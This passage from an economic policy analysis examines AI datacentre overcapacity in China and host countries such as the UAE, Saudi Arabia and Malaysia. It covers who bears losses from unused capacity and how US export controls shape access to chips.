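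The figure of 20 to 30 percent utilisation comes from a July 2025 Reuters report, as Developing Telecoms notes. Reuters gave it as the low end, and The Strategist applies it to "some" western datacentres. The figure therefore describes the worst sites, but people sometimes misread it as a national average.

The 60 percent target is older. The Strategist describes it once as a 60 percent increase in utilisation and once as utilisation above 60 percent. The second description must be right, because the government later repeated the figure as a minimum for every datacentre.

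A State Information Centre study that Pan cites gives an even lower figure, under 5 percent, for the share of time that ordinary processors in privately held servers were busy. Company servers have always sat idle most of the day, so this figure is almost no evidence of how busy AI chips are.

The number of datacentres depends on the definition. A government-backed think tank counted more than 250 built or under construction in June 2024, The Strategist reported 633 large ones operating that year, and Reuters reported at least 7,000 licensed since 2022. Most of the 7,000 must be small. Reuters put government investment at 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023. That is still less than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a single 100-megawatt AI datacentre. Private investors, state telecoms companies and local governments presumably paid for much of the rest.

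These figures leave little doubt that China built too much in the wrong places. More than 100 projects fell through in 2024 because they could not cover their costs, and President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing. But none of these figures measures how much of China's AI computing was idle overall.

### What Beijing did, and utilisation in 2026

The central government responded by limiting new construction and looking for customers for existing datacentres. In 2025 the state planning agency began a nationwide assessment of the sector, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The agency set minimum utilisation levels and banned local governments from taking part in small projects, BTW Media reported. Cities where existing datacentres run below 50 percent utilisation may not add large new ones.

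The industry ministry and the three state telecoms companies also began work on a national cloud service that would sell spare computing capacity from many sites. This is hard to do well because a program written for Nvidia's software will not run unchanged on Huawei's, and distant sites respond more slowly (Tom's Hardware, *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*). By June 2026 China had built more than 70 dedicated links between computing hubs and major regions, according to Xinhua's *中, 컴퓨팅 파워 '규모 경쟁' 넘어 '가치 경쟁'으로* (2026).

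Since 2023 local governments have given AI developers vouchers for computing time, with mixed effects. Beijing and Shanghai offer more generous vouchers than most cities in western China, which draws customers away from the empty sites. In November 2025 the government began to cut electricity bills by up to half for datacentres that use domestic chips. This may have had more to do with helping Chinese chipmakers, whose products use more power than foreign ones for the same work, though The Strategist takes it as further evidence of weak demand.

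The official utilisation rate is now much higher. The ministry put it at 71.4 percent for all computing facilities at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). AI computing capacity had grown by 177 percent in a year, from about 790 to 2,185 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second). If the 71.4 percent rate also applied to AI chips, the AI capacity in use in June 2026 would be about twice the total that existed a year earlier.

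That is far from certain, because the ministry did not explain which measure of utilisation it used, and its figure mixes AI chips with ordinary servers.

Other evidence from 2026 still points to a real but uneven recovery. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, have caused a surge in computing use, according to a market study covered in China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026). A manager at Tencent's cloud business said computing rentals grew by 62 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though Tencent sells computing and so has an interest in such claims. In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) described a shortage of advanced chips in July while older capacity stood idle because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. New demand does not seem to have brought the weakest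 sites into use.

The government still wants datacentres in the west. Its energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a way to use up surplus wind and solar power, according to *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026). This again makes the location of power plants a reason to build datacentres, as it was for many of those that now stand empty.

### How far China is a guide to host countries

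China's experience shows how countries overbuild AI datacentres, but it isn't a guide to how likely this is in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Hundreds of Chinese local governments competed to build datacentres, which were often small and used chips that customers did not want. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each have one state-backed company leading construction, and their sites are large and use the chips most customers ask for. The two countries are therefore unlikely to repeat China's particular mistakes.

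The host countries are more exposed than China in other ways. China has more than a billion people and some of the world's largest technology companies, so when demand for AI grew, much of it was domestic. Its government could also halt construction and direct state companies to buy spare capacity. A Gulf government can stop building too, but it can't order Google or OpenAI to rent more chips. If the foreign tenants leave, there are far fewer domestic users to replace them.

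### Demand in host countries

**The Gulf.** OpenAI expects to use the first phase of Stargate UAE. There is less evidence of demand for the capacity that G42 and Humain want to sell on their own. Just Security reports "some signs of slackening demand" in the region. Humain's managers gave few specifics about their plans in a May 2026 podcast interview. Most new Gulf deals apply existing AI to business, such as G42's work on banking tools with the Spanish bank Santander, and Saudi officials had begun to talk more about using AI than about training it.

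This is thin evidence, because a bad interview is a poor guide to orders and widespread business use of AI also needs chips. But the move away from training matters for the size of the sites, because training one leading model can fill a very large cluster for months, while keeping 100,000 chips busy with inference would take a great many banks and ministries. Humain did receive some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

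Gulf investors are also putting money into computing outside the Gulf. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has increased its stake in a Paris datacentre project whose anchor tenant is Mistral, the leading French AI developer. This may be ordinary diversification, or MGX may expect better returns closer to customers.

**Malaysia.** Johor grew by serving tenants that had already decided to come, including Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This kept the risk of empty buildings low. But in late 2026, the United States moved to block Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian datacentres. According to Parekh, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead. Johor's vacancy rate may not rise for some time, because a tenant with a long lease has to pay for its space even if it has no chips to put there.

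The Indian government has tried to create demand with low prices. Private companies offer chips to a public pool, and the state pays part of the rent for approved start-ups and researchers. By August 2025 the pool offered about 38,000 chips, though some may have been unused, at an average price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. One of the largest early awards, to the start-up Sarvam AI, was for 4,096 chips, or 11 percent of the pool. Even full use at that price would not prove that Indian customers could support a commercial datacentre, which would need to charge several times as much per hour.

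The European Commission said in April 2025 that it wanted up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Together they would have roughly as many chips as the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, but these came from groups that wanted to build or host the sites and did not commit anyone to renting chips. Europe has few companies that train models on that scale, and Mistral, the obvious candidate, already has the Paris project. A gigafactory would therefore need many smaller users or American ones, and relying on American ones would defeat much of the purpose of a European site.

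### Unsold chips and full buildings

Signals from the world market were contradictory in late 2026. Datacentre space was very scarce. A survey by the property firm CBRE found that only 1.4 percent of the 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the main US markets, or about 150 megawatts, was vacant in the first half of the year (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). The same survey found that capacity under construction had risen by 25 percent (Sharma 2026, *Data center market faces all-time low vacancies despite record-breaking construction*). In Atlanta, one of the busiest places for new construction, vacancy was 1 percent in March (Hansen 2026, *Georgia data centers fill up as soon as they’re built*). In late November, *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley 2026) still described tenants taking new space as soon as it was ready.

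Chips were scarce too in the spring, when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster to buying drugs. By the end of November their prices were falling:

| What customers rent | Change in price | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the newest chips, contracts of several years | −30 to −40 percent | A few weeks |
| B200 and B300, one start-up's contracts of three to five years | −20 percent | Compared with the October average |
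| B300, actual deals | −24 percent | Since mid-October |
| H200, actual deals | −16 percent | Since early November |
| B200, actual deals | −9 percent | Since early November |

The top row comes from The Information's reporting, as summarised in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The other rows suggest that the typical fall was smaller. If the B200's price of $9.52 fell by 40 percent, the example site in the previous section would still be profitable as long as it sold 42 percent of its hours. The fall has hurt owners who expected autumn prices to last, but it would not by itself turn a new datacentre into a stranded asset.

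A datacentre can be fully let while chips inside it are idle. Vacancy surveys count the space and power that landlords have not let. Many tenants are cloud companies, which install chips and sell computing time. A cloud company that can't find customers for its chips still occupies the building and pays rent, so the vacancy rate does not change. Tenants also sign leases long before a building opens, so a low vacancy rate in 2026 partly reflects what companies expected in 2024 and 2025.

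A shortage of buildings can cause a surplus of chips, because companies have no use for servers they have nowhere to plug in. 财联社 attributes the price fall partly to construction bottlenecks and higher borrowing costs, which had reduced AI companies' demand for chips. Its other reason is the new American export rule, which left more chips in the United States than the market could absorb at once.

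The weakness may also be limited to small customers. SpaceX's price cut applied to small clusters and brought their rent down to about what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid, so small renters may simply have stopped paying extra for scarcity. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the cut but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. Musk has computing capacity to sell, so his claim calls for some caution, but it fits the low vacancy rates.

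JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. The shortage of space in America is good for host countries, because tenants who can't find room there may look abroad. However, the drop in chip prices hurts any host that planned to buy chips and rent them out itself.

### Whether cheaper computing raises demand

Optimists reply that falling prices will attract new customers. In the 19th century the British economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase the use of coal, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper power. The same could happen with AI, although Phillips found that spending has so far lagged behind use.

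When the price of AI tokens falls and customers use more of them, the effect on datacentre owners depends on why the price fell. Suppose the price halves and customers use twice as many tokens, so AI companies' revenue stays the same. If the price halved because models became twice as efficient, the same number of chips can do the work, and each chip-hour brings in as much as before. If it halved because of a price war, the work takes twice as many chips, and each chip-hour brings in half as much. Datacentres would then be full, but the AI companies renting them would struggle to pay.

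AI models have become more efficient, while OpenAI and Anthropic are undercutting each other's prices and competing with cheap open models. Between late August and late November 2026, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 percent while the rental price of a B200 chip rose by 48 percent, according to Parekh. Demand for chips must have grown faster than supply for most of that time, so cheaper AI did not reduce the need for computing. But to keep its revenue from falling at those prices, Anthropic would have had to sell almost twice as many tokens.

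Customers' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that spending will catch up soon. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses that use AI the most are slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model now does much of their work. If other companies follow, AI use could keep growing for years without bringing in enough money to pay for all the chips.

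If demand for a datacentre arrives five years late, the host country will still have a useful building, but someone will have to buy new chips for it. An AI chip earns money for perhaps three to six years, and the building and its power connection make up only 20 to 30 percent of the cost. Some argue that idle capacity will eventually prove useful. Sixth Tone compares China's empty datacentres to the "dark fibre" left over from the internet bubble of the 1990s and to Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. In both cases investors built too much and later generations benefited. But a railway lasts for many decades, so the comparison works only for the building and its power connection.

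## Who pays when capacity is not used

The 100-megawatt example site costs its owner $1 billion a year whether or not anyone rents its chips. The cost of unsold hours may fall on a tenant, the owner, the owner's lenders, taxpayers in the host country, or households whose electricity bills help pay for an unused power line. Contracts and electricity tariffs determine who pays first.

| Arrangement | Who bears the loss at first | When someone else bears it |
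|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term lease | Tenant | Owner, once the lease ends |
| Take-or-pay contract: the customer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity | Tenant | Owner, if the tenant can't pay or the site is late |
| Purchase guarantee: a third party promises to buy unsold capacity | Guarantor | Owner, if the guarantor can't pay |
| Project debt | Owner | Lender, once the owner's stake is gone |
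| Sovereign wealth fund equity | Host state, as owner | Lender, if there is one |
| Tax exemption | Taxpayer | Nobody |
| Power plant or grid line for one customer | Datacentre, if it owes minimum charges | Other electricity customers |

### Contracts with tenants

Anthropic has some of the largest take-or-pay commitments. It must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, however little of their capacity it uses, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so they still bear the cost if a building is late. Anthropic can also end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026).

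Contracts of similar size can offer very different protection. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The total is nearly $45 billion, about the same as Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft. But either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX can therefore count on only about three months of payments, or 8 percent of the total.

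Nvidia has given guarantees to some companies that buy its chips. In 2025 it agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, can't sell to others. Sacra, a research firm, values that agreement at $6.3 billion. Nvidia also backs about $860 million of the lease payments owed by Nscale, a London company that builds AI datacentres, according to 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*. The weakness is that Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing was low and its own sales were falling. If a host government gave the guarantee instead, taxpayers would bear the loss.

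### Lenders, shareholders and taxpayers

In May, Nscale (2026) announced a $790 million loan from four banks and Eksfin for its datacentre at Narvik, in northern Norway. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes the loan as senior secured project financing for 108 megawatts. Repayment therefore comes from this one site's income, and the lenders have first claim on its assets if it fails.

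At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, 108 megawatts would cost about $4.1 billion. The loan would cover only a fifth of that, or about two-thirds of the cost of the building and its power equipment. If the chips became worthless, the lenders could still hope to recover their money by selling the building and power equipment, if they found a buyer. Nscale and its shareholders would lose far more. The Next Web (2026) describes Eksfin as Norway's state export finance agency, so Norwegian taxpayers would share any loss to the lenders.

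In the Gulf, the main shareholder is usually the state, and shareholders are the last to get paid. A contract between two state-controlled companies, such as Abu Dhabi's developer and its power supplier, only moves a loss from one part of the state to another. A lease protects the UAE only if it requires a foreign company to pay for unused capacity. G42 and its tenants have not published the lease terms for Stargate UAE, so it is unclear how much of any loss OpenAI would bear.

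The cost of a tax exemption depends on the tax. Exempting profits costs the treasury nothing if the datacentre never makes a profit. Exempting chips from sales tax or import duty costs the treasury money as soon as the chips arrive, even if they never run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on an industry that already has plenty of finance. They also found that only a very large subsidy would change a project's returns much, because most of the cost is equipment that sells at similar prices everywhere.

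### Power lines and power plants

A utility usually has to build a datacentre's grid connection before the datacentre uses any power. In peninsular Malaysia, the connection rules of the state-owned utility, TNB (2025), require large customers to declare how much power they will need at their peak. If the actual peak falls short of a reference level, the customer pays a penalty called the Connected Load Charge. The charge applies for six years to new customers and for five years to existing ones that asked for more supply. The rules also define a minimum monthly charge of 2 percent of the supply project's net capital cost, which would repay that cost in 50 months, ignoring interest.

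The penalty therefore makes the datacentre bear the loss for about as long as one set of chips lasts, but transformers and power lines last for decades. If a datacentre closes in its seventh year, other customers will probably have to pay for any part of its connection that nobody else can use.

TNB has built far more capacity for datacentres than they have used so far. By September 2025 it had signed supply agreements for 7.1 gigawatts and completed projects with a combined demand of 3.8 gigawatts, according to TransitionZero, an energy research group. Datacentres used 3 percent of the peninsula's electricity in the first nine months of that year. The peninsula's average demand is roughly 15 gigawatts, so datacentres were drawing about 450 megawatts, or an eighth of what TNB had completed for them. Much of this gap is normal, because some sites had only just connected and new datacentres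 take time to fill. But if Johor loses its Chinese tenants, some of that capacity may stay unused after the penalty period ends.

Malaysia also raised its electricity prices in July 2025. The base tariff rose 14 percent, to 45.62 sen (about 11 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, and network and capacity charges rose too, according to W.Media's *Data centers in Malaysia brace for higher electricity bills* (2025). Busy datacentres therefore pay more towards the grid. The increase adds little to the bills of empty ones, which use little electricity and have low peak demand, so the Connected Load Charge is still needed for them.

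Contracts for new power plants can last much longer than the penalty period. DayOne, a Singapore-based datacentre company, signed a 21-year contract with TNB for up to 500 megawatts of renewable power (DayOne, 2025). A TNB subsidiary will supply the power from new solar plants. DayOne's tenants may replace their chips four or five times in that time. The announcement gives only a maximum, so it is unclear how much power DayOne must pay for if its tenants leave. The loss would be limited because TNB could sell the solar power to other customers.

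### When the tenant cannot pay

A take-or-pay contract protects the owner only while the tenant can pay, and very few companies sign contracts large enough to finance an AI datacentre. AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing in November 2026. OpenAI accounted for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, together 89 percent of the total. Microsoft was third with $70.9 billion. These figures are face values, and some include optional spending.

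Anthropic can probably pay its bills for now. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and has since raised $81 billion on the stock market.

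Anthropic needs growth to pay its later bills. Half of the $900.9 billion is due before the end of 2030, and Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Growth has helped so far, as computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent of it a year later (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). The same fixed bills would be much harder to pay if revenue fell.

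OpenAI matters more to Abu Dhabi and has weaker finances. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that its planned spending on computing grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its contracts.

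If OpenAI stopped paying, the owners of Stargate UAE would need new tenants in a very weak market, because OpenAI would also be giving up capacity at its other sites. Gulf investment in OpenAI adds to the risk for the host, which could lose the rent and the value of its shares at the same time.

Nscale also depends on two customers. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85 percent of its $103.4 billion in contracts, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Only $2.6 billion of its contracts were active at the end of August. Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract, for a campus in West Virginia, can end if Nscale misses its milestones, and no lender has made a binding commitment to fund the construction. Nscale already has $5.5 billion of debt and has told investors that it will need more capital, according to *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

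Tenants have withdrawn from some of Nscale's sites outside the United States. In April 2026 OpenAI left its Stargate projects in Norway and the United Kingdom. In October Microsoft pulled out of a lease at Loughton, near London, which the British government had promoted as a major national AI datacentre. Grid officials had reportedly told Nscale that Loughton would get no power until the 2030s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).

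Norway did much better. Microsoft took over from OpenAI at Narvik, even though the site is six months behind schedule, according to Kommersant's *The Telegraph* (2026). Narvik's developers noted in a 2025 filing carried by FinancialReports that the area has plenty of hydropower and some of the cheapest electricity in Europe. Power that another tenant wanted seems to have protected Narvik better than its agreement with OpenAI did.

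### Building in stages

A developer can also limit its losses by building less at first. Suppose one developer builds 1 gigawatt at once, while another builds 200 megawatts and keeps an option on land and power for another 800 megawatts. Each 100 megawatts has the same number of chips and the same costs as the example site.

If demand is strong, both can sell 80 percent of their hours at an average price of $5. If demand is weak, the price is $3 and customers want only 40 percent of the hours of a 1-gigawatt site. That is still enough to sell 80 percent of the hours at a 200-megawatt site. The cautious developer adds the other 800 megawatts two years later, but only if demand is strong. At a discount rate of 6 percent, profits that arrive two years later are worth 11 percent less. Over four years of operation for each set of chips, the results are:

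| Plan | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW at once | $25.9 billion profit | $21.1 billion loss |
| 200 MW, with an option on 800 MW | $23.6 billion profit | $0.4 billion loss |

Let D be the profit lost by waiting if demand is strong, here $2.3 billion, and L the loss avoided if demand is weak, here $20.6 billion. If q is the probability of weak demand, waiting is better when

q × L > (1 − q) × D,

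which is the same as

q > D / (D + L).

In this example, waiting is better if the chance of weak demand is above 10 percent. The threshold is so low because the cautious developer has not yet bought the chips for the other 800 megawatts. It rises if waiting costs more:

| Change to the example | D | Waiting is better if the chance of weak demand exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3 billion | 10 percent |
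| Strong demand means $10 per chip-hour | $8.4 billion | 29 percent |
| The later 800 MW earns half as much, because competitors opened first | $11.5 billion | 36 percent |
| The customer for the later 800 MW goes elsewhere for good | $20.7 billion | 50 percent |

A developer with a solvent tenant ready to sign for a full gigawatt should therefore probably build the full gigawatt. Without such a tenant, the chance of weak demand is hard to put below 10 percent, because chip prices fell so quickly in late 2026. Keeping open the option to build the full gigawatt later need not cost much. If the developer spent $1 billion early on a grid connection for the full gigawatt, the threshold would rise only to 11 percent.

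Stargate UAE also starts with 200 megawatts, but preparations for the next phase began before the first chips were running. Its owners will therefore learn little about demand before they commit more money.

It also matters who holds the option to expand. Nscale leased 240 megawatts of capacity at a site in Texas for Microsoft, which had an option to add 700 megawatts from late 2027. In November 2026 Microsoft decided not to use the option, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). Microsoft could wait before deciding, while Nscale now has to find another customer if it wants to expand.

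### What is left after a failure

Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt datacentre costs $37.9 billion, of which about $26.5 billion is IT equipment. If it stood empty for four years, the chips would be near the end of their useful life, while the building and its power and cooling systems would have 11 of their 15 years left. If the building and these systems lost value evenly, they would be worth about $8.3 billion, or 22 percent of the datacentre's original cost.

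The land, power connection and fibre-optic links would probably hold their value best. The building's value is less certain, because later chips may need more power in each rack and a different cooling system. Old chips can hold their value during a shortage, as the H100 did in 2026, but after a failure caused by weak demand, there would be plenty of newer chips to rent.

Idle datacentres are usually compared to the fibre-optic glut of around 2000, when telecoms companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed and most of it was unused. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide undersea network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. ST Telemedia, a company owned by the Singaporean state, later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million. Internet companies then grew for years using cheap capacity.

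Unused fibre could still be used when demand grew, because much of the money had gone into trenches and glass, which last for decades. Engineers could also greatly increase the capacity of an old cable by replacing the equipment at its ends. The new owner of a failed AI datacentre would get a cheap building with a power connection, but would have to spend another $26.5 billion on chips to fill it.

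The comparison with fibre is more accurate about who gains and who loses. Users and later owners benefited from cheap fibre, while the original shareholders lost nearly everything. In Malaysia, private developers would bear most of the loss, and whoever bought their sites would benefit. In Abu Dhabi, the state would bear much of the loss, but it would still have the land and power supply for a second attempt.

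## How the country that supplies the chips can change access

A datacentre owner with land, a power connection and a solvent tenant still has to buy new chips every few years, and needs US consent to buy the best ones. The US government can withhold that consent, attach conditions to it or change the terms after the building is finished. It can also pressure the American companies that supply the software and run the site.

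### Licences for new chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides which chips need a licence, and for which countries and buyers. It sorts countries into groups, such as A:5 for close allies, D:4 for countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Moving a country to another group can change what every datacentre there may buy.

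If a licence is refused, a site keeps the chips it already has but cannot add more or, later, replace old ones. The owner would eventually have a building and a power connection but no competitive computing to sell. Delaying a licence does damage sooner, because a finished building earns nothing while it waits for chips.

The United States can restrict access to chips within days. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia needed no licence for AI chips. On 16 November the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule that required one for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS cited the risk of diversion. It exempted qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States, so an American cloud company in Johor can still import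 chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The public could comment only after the rule was in force.

Some of the reasons for this change lay outside the five countries. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) reported that the rule was the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Commerce Department did not write the rule alone, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A host government on good terms with the Commerce Department may therefore still be surprised by a rule from other parts of the US government.

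### Conditions on chips already installed

US export rules still apply to chips after delivery, covering transfers within the host country as well as shipments out of it, and a licence can add obligations. The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain in 2025 on condition that the companies met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security.

The duties can also grow after the chips arrive. Under the November 2026 rule, a datacentre anywhere may need a licence if it starts providing large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. This applies even if the original export was legal and the present owner had no part in it. Datacentres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

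Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "significant but contestable". An owner who challenged them in court might win, but it will need American chips again in a few years, and few companies would want to sue the agency that approves their next order.

Conditions on access to chips also work only if someone checks compliance. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect a site. Much of the information about who uses the chips therefore comes from the operator.

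### Software and repair

AI chips need drivers, security updates and spare parts. The export rules cover software and technical information for controlled chips as well as the chips themselves, so the supplier country could cut off support without entering the datacentre. The rules also forbid anyone to service equipment they know was exported illegally.

There is no public case of the United States doing this to a large foreign AI datacentre. The closest precedent comes from chip factories. In October 2022, after Washington restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese plants, American equipment makers withdrew engineers from the memory-chip company YMTC, but YMTC kept producing chips.

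A datacentre would probably decline slowly too. If 5 percent of its working chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, a site that started with 100,000 chips would have about 81,000 left after four years. Tenants might leave before that, because new AI models often need new versions of the software and known security flaws would stay unfixed.

### Orders to the companies that run the site

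An order to an American operator could take effect much faster, because the operator controls the accounts and can shut a user out within minutes. International law allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, which is why *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes operators as "jurisdictional hooks". The US government could require them to record who uses large amounts of computing, check whether AI companies keep their commitments, or enforce its rules. The United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data held in other countries.

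Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far this power extends. In 2024 they looked for datacentre projects in 193 countries using Perplexity, an AI search tool. They ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a total announced investment of $360 billion. They then recorded who ran each project or provided its cloud services, and weighted the projects by investment because the number of chips was public for few of them.

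| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18 percent | 48 percent | 56 percent |
| Chinese company | 8 percent | 5 percent | 0 percent |
| Other company from the host country | 10 percent | 11 percent | 19 percent |
| Other foreign company | 12 percent | About 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Not identified | 53 percent | 36 percent | 25 percent |

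American companies therefore run relatively few of the projects, but these are much larger than average. They account for 75 percent of investment in projects with a known operator. Their share of all investment could be from 48 to 84 percent, depending on who runs the projects with no identified operator.

These figures are a better measure of announced spending than of chips in operation. Many projects had no published cost, while large American companies tend to publicise theirs, so the weighting may exaggerate the American share. China is also poorly covered because it publishes little about its computing projects. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. Those deals rely heavily on American operators, so a newer count could well show a higher American share.

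A host country that wants independence needs more than a datacentre in its own territory. Even with a local operator, it would still need American licences, software and parts. Using Chinese chips would avoid most of these constraints but make the host dependent on China instead. Richardson and colleagues suggest that some countries would do better to spend their money on AI applications and training workers, or to negotiate terms with the foreign companies. A government that mainly wants its hospitals and ministries to keep working could also reserve a small part of the capacity for a local operator and keep spare parts in the country.

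### A tax on building abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Trump told reporters that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI datacentres in other countries. He had not yet told his officials about it, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He gave no rate or starting date and did not say which companies would pay.

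*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump first said the government would not allow companies to build datacentres abroad, then said they could do so but would pay for it. This left it unclear whether he meant a ban or a tax. He also said that his administration would stop a planned datacentre in Finland. He argued that the jobs should stay in America and that China would otherwise take the datacentres.

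Only Congress can create a tax, so this one may never exist. But the president can make foreign projects expensive in other ways, because his officials decide on export licences.

A tax would not have to be very large to change where companies build. On the Carnegie study's peacetime figures, a 100-megawatt site in the UAE is worth about $350 million more than one in the United States, so a tax above that amount, roughly 9 percent of the capital cost, would make the American site the better choice. If the American site opened a year later, the tax would have to exceed about $890 million, nearly a quarter of the capital cost. Such delays are likely where residents oppose new datacentres, and the Associated Press describes that opposition as widespread.

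Trump also did not say whether renting a datacentre counts as building one. G42 is building Stargate UAE and OpenAI will use it, so a tax on builders might not apply to OpenAI's use of the project. Three days after his remarks, the Commerce Department agreed to let American companies run datacentres in Qatar with up to 200,000 advanced chips. Investors can't tell from this whether the administration wants American companies to build in the Gulf.

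### US policy towards the Gulf, 2023 to 2025

The United States first restricted the Gulf's access to AI chips as part of its policy towards China. It had limited sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to other countries through which China might obtain them. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the best AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

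In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a faster process in which it could approve a foreign datacentre in advance, so that suppliers would not need a separate licence for each shipment (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). The datacentre's owner accepted closer supervision in return for more reliable deliveries.

In its last week, the Biden administration replaced this country-by-country approach with a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 15 January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, covered chips and the weights of some advanced AI models. It would have let close allies buy freely. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Malaysia, would each have had a limit equal to about 50,000 H100 chips in total up to the end of 2027, though approved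 companies could have brought in more. By comparison, the quota in the May 2025 deal with the UAE was 500,000 chips a year.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, as Trump began his visit to the Gulf, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would withdraw and replace the rule. BIS stopped enforcing it at once but did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies had to decide for themselves how to treat it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO to determine whether the press release was itself a rule.

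Some companies were also unsure whether older controls still required Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China to have a licence. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, BIS confirmed that they did (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

The 2023 licence requirement still applied to the Gulf after the United States dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, so G42 and Humain had to wait until November 2025 for permission to buy 35,000 chips (almost certainly 35,000 each).

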